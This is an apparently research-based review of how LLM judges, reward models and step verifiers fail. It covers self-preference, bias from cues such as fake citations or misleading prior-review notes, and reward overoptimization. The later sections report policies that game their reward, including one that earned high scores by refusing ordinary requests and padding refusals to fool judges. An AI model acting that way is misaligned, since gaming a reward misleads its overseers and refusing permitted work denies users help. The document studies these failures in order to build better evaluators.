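In this example the judge is 4 points worse in general, which leaves 11 points of apparent self-preference. If it had picked the third model's wrong answers 34% of the time, only 1 point would be left, and the judge would be generally weak rather than biased toward its own answers.

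Even the 11 points may have nothing to do with authorship, because a model that gets a question wrong often lacks the knowledge to judge answers to it. Roytburg and colleagues (2026), cited in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing answers. The third model's wrong answers should therefore be to the same questions the judge got wrong, and ideally reach the same wrong result. If the judge accepts those as often as its own, a reference answer will probably help more than a judge from another company.

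### How large the bias is

Chen and colleagues estimated quality from the majority verdict of three outside judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers its own answer, minus the share in which the outside judges prefer that answer. On 500 general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. The outside judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had if anything underrated itself. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's would have made Qwen look slightly biased, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs.

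Small judges had much higher bias scores than large ones. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased, but the pattern could also arise because small models are poor judges. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers half the time. If outside judges preferred those answers only 5% of the time, its bias score would be 45 points.

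Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, first tested whether each judge could recognize a clearly better answer. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. When two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points, seven of the 20 models picked the better one less than 80% of the time, so the researchers disregarded those models' bias scores.

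The self-preference test used pairs of answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25. Each judge compared each pair in both orders, and its choice counted only if it picked the same answer both times. The bias score is how often the judge chose its own answer minus how often it chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose another model's designated answer | Bias |
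|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 40% | 37% | +2 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12% | 27% | −15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 points |

Of the 13 competent judges, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four favored other models' answers by more than 8, and three were close to neutral. Two DeepSeek models from the same line differ by 20 points, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

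These scores reflect the judge's general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, as well as any bias towards its own work. Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences, but their baseline counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn. It therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever its preferences. A judge that favours and writes long answers will still get a positive score. For a buyer comparing models, that is a reason to avoid the judge.

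Asking narrower questions reduced the bias. The researchers had four models with strong self-preference choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. Bias fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 70%, to about 9 points, so the other three must have improved much less. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

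### Telling a judge who wrote the answer

To remove differences in wording, Chae and colleagues had ten models choose from a list of 200 one-sentence story elements. Each model picked the 20 it would use for a story, and repeated this 30 times. All ten models then rated the resulting 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

On the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers fitted a statistical model that accounted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. They also left out two judges that barely told the selections apart: on every criterion, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. With these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95%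 interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

An individual judge can still show self-preference when the average effect across judges is zero. When Chae and colleagues let the effect differ between judges, its standard deviation was about 0.4 to 0.6 points, so some judges may favor their own selections while others score them lower. Anyone using a single judge needs an estimate for that judge.

In a second experiment, the prompt labeled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, and half of the labels were false. The label alone shifted the average rating by 0.43 points, and it made no difference who had really made the selection. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly raised its scores for work labeled as its own, GPT-5.5 mostly lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's, and six judges did both.

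The effect also appeared with 90 full-length research proposals, where the "own" label added 0.20 points to the overall rating on a 10-point scale. The label raised ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

This bias is the easiest to remove because the user controls the prompt, which should contain no model names or phrases such as "your previous answer". Systems that ask a model to review its own draft are particularly prone to the bias, since the conversation often presents the draft as the model's own. Moving the draft into a new prompt without attribution is a simple precaution, though Chae and colleagues didn't test it.

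### Preference within model families

Choosing a different model from the same developer does not avoid self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, September 2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers. A win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5. If the verdict changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

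| Family that wrote the answers | Average score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 points |

Every family scored higher with its own judge than with the others, by 6.7 points on average (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). This lift compares the scores different judges gave the same answers, so it holds answer quality fixed. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, which makes it misleading to compare the scores one judge gave different families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other families an average of 0.460, so it would appear to have a bias of 16 points, while the Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501 and would appear to have none. Once quality is taken into account,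 the two judges have the same lift.

The researchers also had two people compare a sample of the answers without knowing who had written them. Adding their verdicts to the analysis did not shrink the family effect. But the two agreed on only about two-thirds of the items, so the analysis could have missed small differences in quality. The models are now old, and the study left out maths, code and commercial judges.

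### Why it happens

Judges may favor their own writing because they recognize it. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at identifying their own text also favored it more. The labeling experiment shows that an authorship label can change a judge's rating, but not that judges infer who wrote a text without a label.

There is more direct evidence for familiar wording as an explanation. Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge could predict the answers it graded. Judges typically gave a token a probability of about 0.50 in answers from their own family and 0.25 in answers from others. Accounting for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%. But predictable text might also be better, so the 61% does not measure how much bias familiarity causes.

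Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. The bias score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Some bias remained, so wording is probably not the only cause. The story-element experiment is only weak evidence against wording as a cause, because none of the judges had written the sentences they were rating.

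Shared training data also seems to affect self-preference. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen base model on the same collection of conversations. The resulting models had bias scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba trained themselves. Training on the same data presumably gave the two models similar styles and standards. A judge may therefore also favor a competitor's model that learned from the judge's outputs, so checking the developer's name is not enough to show that a judge is independent.

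### Scalar reward models and step-level verifiers

A scalar reward model doesn't write answers, but it is built from a language model and keeps some of that model's biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to prefer words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively higher. The difference was medium-sized, at about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

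The same difference was already present in the word probabilities of the original Gemma and Llama models. To see whether training removes it, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both on identical preference data. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between Qwen-based models and the other two. The researchers tested one-word answers about values, so their results do not establish that a reward model overrates whole answers from its own base model.

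The choice of base model affects a reward model's abilities as well as its values. In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues found that their best reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6 in maths, while one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 69.9.

In Malik and colleagues' training runs, the reward models that produced worse policies were mostly those with a different ancestry from the policy, although these findings seem to favor an unrelated reward model. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did badly with the policy, Tulu 3 8B, even though both descend from the same pretrained Llama model. Changing a training setting did not close the gap. Reward models whose training prompts differed from the policy's also did worse.

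The two sets of results are compatible, because in training every answer comes from the same policy. A fixed bonus for the policy's family raises all the scores equally and cancels out when the algorithm compares them. When an evaluator compares two developers' models, only one of them gets the bonus. So it makes sense to train with a reward model related to the policy and to measure the finished policy with an unrelated evaluator.

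None of these studies tested step-level verifiers for self-preference. These verifiers could plausibly have it, because they also start from language models and many learn from labels that a language model wrote. The test with wrong answers works for them too. The user collects wrong steps written by models from the verifier's own family and from other families, then counts how often the verifier and an outside verifier accept steps from each group.

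### Policies that grade themselves

Some developers now use the policy as its own judge. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a generative reward model and follows written grading criteria. They also describe Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as critiquing its own answers by comparing them in pairs. They say neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

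When a policy grades its own answers, the judge and the policy are the same model, and its judging can improve along with its answers. A general preference for its own work does little harm when all the candidates are its own. But if it rewards familiar wording, it may push itself towards its most typical answers. It also applies the same misconceptions when judging as when answering. If it has learned a false theorem, it will use the theorem in its answers and then mark those answers as correct.

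Written criteria don't necessarily prevent self-preference. Pombal and colleagues (2026), cited by Awuni and colleagues, found that judges favored models from their own family even when following a rubric. The self-checking results from Hard2Verify were mixed, so a developer has to measure self-preference for each policy. One way is to keep a set of questions with known answers out of training and compare how many wrong answers the policy and an unrelated judge accept at each stage. If the policy accepts more and more while the unrelated judge's rate stays flat, the policy's grading is becoming less accurate.

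### What a mixed panel can remove

Averaging scores across a panel dilutes each judge's self-preference. If one of four judges is related to a candidate and adds 8 points to its score, the panel's average rises by only 2. If every candidate has one related judge on the panel, the bonuses only partly cancel, because their size differs between model families. With the bonuses that Awuni and colleagues measured, a balanced panel would still add about one point more to Gemma's score than to Llama's. Using only judges unrelated to any candidate avoids these bonuses, if enough good ones exist.

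The makeup of a panel of judges can decide close contests. Awuni and colleagues compared their balanced panel with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, and 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes changed. It's worth recomputing the results with each judge left out in turn, because if the winner changes, the evidence is too weak to name a winner.

Panels work best when their members' biases point in different directions. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that ten judges gave themselves with the scores they got from the others. On one benchmark, the judges' scores for themselves ranged from 38% below the others' scores for GPT-4o to 90% above them for GLM-4-Flash. The researchers then trained a small network, without human labels, to adjust each verdict so that the judges' rankings moved closer to their average. On a separate set of 100 prompts,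 the average correlation between the judges' scores and human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

Agreement is not the same as accuracy, however. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges like long answers, their average will too, and the correction may then make a good judge worse. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help much either. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth about

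n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth two. For errors that all the judges share, the panel needs evidence from outside, such as an answer key, a program that runs the code, or a sample of items that people have graded without knowing who wrote them.

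## Testing whether irrelevant features change the verdict

Authorship, the order of two answers, an angry tone, an invented citation and many other things can affect a verdict without affecting quality. To test for such effects, a user takes prompts that the evaluator has already judged, changes one thing that should not matter, and counts how many verdicts change.

An evaluator that ignored the answers would pass this test, so the user also needs to make a change that should affect the verdict, such as inserting an error into the better answer. If the verdict stays the same, stable verdicts under irrelevant changes are weak evidence that the evaluator is judging quality.

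*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates such tests in a benchmark called CALM, which covers twelve possible biases. In some tests, a language model rewrites one of the answers, for example to pad it or add a fake citation. In others, a template inserts a fixed sentence, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer answer B. In one test, the model scrambles the better answer's reasoning but keeps its conclusion, so the verdict should change.

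### Subtracting chance changes

Many generative judges sometimes change their verdict when they get exactly the same prompt again. A raw count of changed verdicts includes these chance changes, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract them:

excess = share changed with the cue − share changed on plain repetition

The cue is whatever the test adds or alters, such as a fake citation. Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers, and 20 verdicts (10%) change when the user sends the same prompts again. With the fake citation added, 52 verdicts (26%) change, which is an excess of 16 percentage points over the repeat run.

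The excess can understate a cue's effect because chance can reverse a change the cue caused. In this example, the citation may change 40 of the 200 verdicts. If chance reverses 4 of those and changes 16 of the other 160, 36 + 16 = 52 verdicts differ. The true effect is then 20 points, while the measured excess is 16, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 23 for 200 pairs.

Subtracting the verdict changes that happen by chance can alter which kind of evaluator looks more robust. In Lukassen's study, the typical decision model was more robust than the typical 2026 generative judge in eight of eleven tests on the raw counts, but in only three after the subtraction. Scalar reward models don't need this correction, because they return the same score for the same text.

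### Decision models and generative judges

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's tests on eight decision models and seven generative judges. They left out three tests that concern a judge's own reasoning or answers, because decision models write neither, and added three tests of their own. They called an evaluator biased on a test only if the whole 95% interval for its excess was above 5 points.

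| Change | Biased decision models (of 8) | Biased 2026 judges (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone on either answer | 8 | 5 |
| Answers swap places | 8 | 0 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 5 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 7 | 3 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| Famous model named as author of the worse answer | 3 | 0 |
| Padding on the better answer | 3 | 5 |
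| Padding on the worse answer | 1 | 0 |
| Scrambled reasoning in the better answer | 1 | 1 |
| Note on an assistant's identity | 1 | 0 |
| Note on an assistant's favorite food | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral note ("software engineer") | 0 | 0 |

Each decision model was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. Overall they were more biased than the 2026 judges, mainly because of answer order, claimed majorities and famous names.

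Tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42% and the 2026 judges' from 97% to 30%. But both answers in these pairs reach the right result and differ mainly in clarity, which the rewrite may also have damaged. One angry version begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a tutor might reasonably prefer the other answer, so some of the drop may reflect sound judgment.

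A test should add the cue to each answer in turn, as the citation results show. The typical decision model was right on 66% of the original pairs. Its accuracy rose to 81% with a fake citation on the worse answer and fell to 41% with one on the better answer. The model was marking down whichever answer had the citation, but a user who tested citations only on the worse answer would have concluded that they made the model more accurate. Some of the citations were implausible, including a Nelson Mandela quote about a bird leaving its nest, so the results may not apply to real sources.

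Position bias has almost disappeared from new generative judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than chance would for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 more for GPT-4o, but at most 6 more for any 2026 judge. For decision models the figure was 8 to 24, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Users can remove this bias by asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. This doubles the number of model calls, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

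Turning a language model into a decision model can add a bias. Perplexity and Cloudflare both built decision models on Qwen3.8-27B. Beyond the changes expected by chance, a claim of majority support changed 26 and 27 of 100 verdicts for these two models, compared with 6 for Qwen itself. The study does not establish whether the extra training, the request format or the lack of a written explanation is responsible.

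A note that an assistant was, for instance, Black or a refugee changed about 3 of 100 verdicts beyond chance for the typical decision model, but a neutral note that it was a software engineer changed 4. Without this control, the first result could have looked like prejudice. The comparison doesn't show that the models treat these groups fairly, because real text usually reveals identity through names, dialect or topic rather than a note.

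The eight decision models changed 88% to 99% of their verdicts when the reasoning was scrambled. But the test was easy. One scrambled solution calculated the price of a magazine by dividing by a number of unicorn horns. A model could pass this test and still miss subtle errors.

Well-calibrated decision models could still be biased. Liquid AI's D1 had an expected calibration error of 0.07 on one set of prompts and 0.08 on the other, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 30% when the better answer had an emotional tone. Across the eight models, calibration and bias had no consistent relationship.

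A model's confidence can still help show which verdicts most cues could change. Leaving aside tone and citations on the better answer, cues changed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. Sending uncertain verdicts to a second judge should therefore catch many of these errors. It wouldn't protect against tone, which changed about half of even the most confident verdicts when it was on the better answer. The second judge also needs testing, because decision models and generative judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

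Decision models have other advantages. Six of the eight repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on everyday prompts, while the 2026 judges repeated 91% to 98%. The typical 2026 judge also cost 37 times as much as a decision model and took six times as long. A decision model is a good choice for pairwise comparisons if the user can run each pair in both orders and remove popularity claims and model names from the prompt. If those cues have to stay, a 2026 generative judge is safer.

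Researchers have also found that some generative judges accept answers with no content, and that retraining nearly removes this fault.

### Scalar reward models

Lukassen and colleagues didn't test scalar reward models, because these typically score each response separately. Five of the nine CALM tests change the order of the responses or refer to them by label, so those tests don't apply to scalar reward models. Changes to the wording of a response can still affect its score.

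In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered items from the original RewardBench in 28 ways, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. They tested seven scalar and three generative reward models, all among the best available in late 2024, and found large drops in accuracy for both kinds. The scalar model that was most accurate on the unaltered items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

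RewardBench's maths pairs are flawed because the right response always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy came from recognizing the format.

Other changes were more adversarial than anything in ordinary use, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the wrong code. For a standard reward model that Wu's team trained, paraphrasing lowered accuracy on chat by 5 points, while the other changes lowered it by 16 on average. The overall drops are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of everyday rewording.

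To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues added a second term to its training loss:

(r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y′))²

Here s is the human rating of response y, and y′ is a paraphrase of y. The added term penalizes the model for scoring the two versions differently, and α, set to 10, controls the weight of that penalty. The table shows accuracy on the original items and then on the altered ones.

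| Category | Standard training | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Maths and code | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The drops became smaller in every category, even though the model was trained only on paraphrases. But it scored 2 to 6 points lower on the original items, and on safety it also scored lower on the altered items. The training data contained no safety-specific examples, so someone who needs a safety filter would have to add some. In best-of-64 selection and a related training method, a Llama judge preferred the results obtained with the new model in up to 59% of comparisons.

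A later paper, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), is more reassuring about paraphrases. Rewording every response changed the accuracy of six scalar reward models by at most 2.1 points. But a small change in accuracy doesn't mean that few verdicts changed. If 15 of 200 verdicts go from right to wrong and another 15 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 15% of the verdicts have changed.

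A change in wording can also weaken a preference without reversing it. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the Bradley–Terry probability that the better response wins. If that probability falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the verdict is the same but much less secure. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so an average of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives an effect size of 0.3. The paper also corrects for testing ten kinds of change at once, because ten independent tests at the 5% level would otherwise produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

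Length needs its own test, because longer responses often contain more information. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes one way to separate length from information. A language model lengthens a response without adding content, then shortens the lengthened version, and the user compares the scores of these two rewrites. The paper reports that a modified training objective made its reward models' scores insensitive to length.

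### Step-level verifiers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter step-level verifiers, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They had GPT-4o alter solutions from ProcessBench and compared the overall scores before and after. Rewording, padding, shortening and reordering within a step lowered the average score by only 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so by this measure style hardly affects either verifier's scores.

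The verifiers were less reliable when the score should have fallen. In one test, Tiwari and colleagues attached each solution to an unrelated question, so that a solution about Jeff's walk to work appeared under a question about the length of a rope. Qwen's verifier often still gave the solution a high score. They write that Skywork's verifier reliably caught the mismatch, with scores typically falling by about 0.8. But their summary table shows an average fall of 0.20 for Skywork's verifier and 0.32 for Qwen's, so it's unclear which did better.

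Deleting the whole question lowered the average score from Qwen's verifier by only 0.07. Solutions often restate the facts they use, so a verifier can check much of the working without the question, but it can't check whether the solution answers what the user asked.

Both verifiers also missed some false assumptions. In one example, a problem about remainders, GPT-4o added the assumption that two numbers were both greater than 20. Qwen's verifier cut the score almost to zero for some solutions with false assumptions and barely changed it for others. Skywork's lowered its scores by 0.15 on average, partly because it estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and an assumption that the solution never uses may not affect that chance. Someone checking a proof would still want the verifier to flag the assumption.

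The wrong-question test is easy to repeat because it needs no new labels. A user can shuffle the questions among 50 solutions on similar topics and count how many solutions still pass. A verifier whose scores stay stable under style edits can still be unsafe as a training reward. Policies that Tiwari's team trained on such scores learned to raise them without solving more problems.

### Judges that use tools

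Judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files before giving a verdict should depend less on what the prompt claims, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a false prior opinion could still change their verdicts.

In November 2026, they reported tests of four such judges on five sets of tasks completed by AI agents. Programs had already established whether each agent succeeded. The judges assessed every task three times without a note and three times with a note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict. The researchers compared the majority verdict from each three to reduce the effect of random variation. Adding the note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks.

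In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge checked the database and found all 200 rows, but still failed the agent because the note had described the task as incomplete. Brown and colleagues had three language models classify such errors. For the two Claude judges, 67% and 75% of the harmful changes were cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, so more investigation won't necessarily help.

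The note's effect depended on its wording. Claims that an error was present had much more effect than requests to check for one, and confident wording had more effect than "might". But even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

The best remedy in the study was a one-line warning that prior reviews might be unreliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation, so many of those the warning prevented were probably cases where the model deferred to a note that happened to be right.

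Brown and colleagues want judges that can weigh a prior opinion against the evidence. Until such judges exist, it is safer to leave earlier reviews out of the prompt and compare them with the judge's verdict afterwards. A person can then look at the cases where the two disagree.

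## Using an evaluator as the reward in training

An evaluator that isn't swayed by fake citations or misleading notes can still fail as a training reward. Tests for such cues use outputs chosen in advance, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. It shifts toward whichever outputs score highest, including those that score highest by mistake, which is how reward hacking starts.

Training exposes evaluator errors that benchmarks miss because it makes rare outputs common. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a kind of phrase that the evaluator overrates. A sample of 200 responses will probably contain none. But if each update raises the odds of such a response by 10%, about half of the policy's responses will contain such a phrase after 72 updates. Best-of-N is safer at moderate N because the policy doesn't change.

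### Rising reward, falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect on scalar reward models, using GPT-3 models as policies. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold evaluator, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each trained model and had the gold evaluator score the results. The trained model's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

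They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence, averaged over the new policy's responses:

KL = average of log [P_new(response) / P_old(response)]

For best-of-N, this is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. With d = √KL, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

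α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the evaluator's errors cancel it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 148 responses. At d = 4, the gold score has fallen back to its starting value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

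Larger reward models and more training data led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less, since gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

Simple random error would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the trained score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

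Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With variances of 1 and 0.25, that is 0.8 points, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. The drop suggests that the policy finds outputs on which the evaluator is systematically wrong, although noise with a different distribution could also cause a drop.

Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score at a given KL was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

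More preference data lets a policy move further before quality suffers, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold evaluator of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the limit on KL. Whichever of log M and K is smaller limits the gain, so K should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises √log M by just 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. But they tested best-of-N and a related reweighting of the policy's outputs, and reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain, so its KL limit needs separate tuning.

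### Reasoning judges as rewards

Reasoning judges usually do better than answer-only judges on pairwise benchmarks, so they might also be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), using general instructions that have no answer key. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons at length. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and they used its output to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

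The answer-only judges learned to predict the gold scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate both the gold evaluator's written reasoning and its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

Liu and colleagues used each judge to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on fixed data, where 100 is perfect, and how the policies trained with it turned out.

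| Judge used as the reward | Agreement on fixed data | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Rises, then collapses |
| Answer-only, 14B, with gold evaluator's rubrics | 89.7 | Same pattern of reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained without gold reasoning | 86.0 | Same pattern of reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained on gold reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained on gold reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

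A judge's agreement on fixed data did not predict the gold scores of the policies trained against it. The answer-only judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but its policies still hacked the reward. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement, and its policies earned high gold scores. Larger answer-only judges only delayed the hacking, and KL penalties at four different strengths did not prevent it.

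However, when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, they found that it had earned its high gold scores by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that made the refusals look correct to a judge. All of the roughly 100 examples they inspected followed this pattern. The gold evaluator's prompt already warned about such manipulation, and rewriting the prompt several times did not help the evaluator detect it.

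The misleading outputs also scored well with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared pairs of responses on the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. This 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing part, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1. A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge learned a different set of manipulations and scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

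Every kind of judge therefore led to reward hacking in this study. The hacking showed up in the gold evaluator's scores for policies trained with the answer-only judges and with the reasoning judges that were trained without the gold evaluator's reasoning, but not for those trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that had learned from that reasoning. Those two judges probably shared the gold evaluator's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to exploit one of them could also get high scores from the gold evaluator.

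The gold scores rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000, then much faster, as one would expect if a rare but highly rewarded kind of output gradually became common. A developer who stopped at step 500 would have seen a modest improvement and might never have discovered the problem.

### The opposite result in creative writing

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues found that answer-only judges usually trained better policies. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It gave its verdicts without reasoning and was right 79% of the time. They trained Qwen3 judges on those verdicts, then used the judges to train policies to write short stories.

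The researchers trained the policies with online direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The gold evaluator then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 126 Elo points corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons.

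The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size, but the answer-only judges produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings:

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge's lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
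| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. But each comparison uses one training run per judge, so the intervals do not account for variation between runs.

One policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge showed the pattern that Gao and colleagues described. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

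A more accurate version of the same judge could also be a worse reward. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator 79.2% of the time after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the policy trained with the 300-step version as the reward was weaker. A developer who keeps several versions of a judge should therefore try others as the reward besides the most accurate one.

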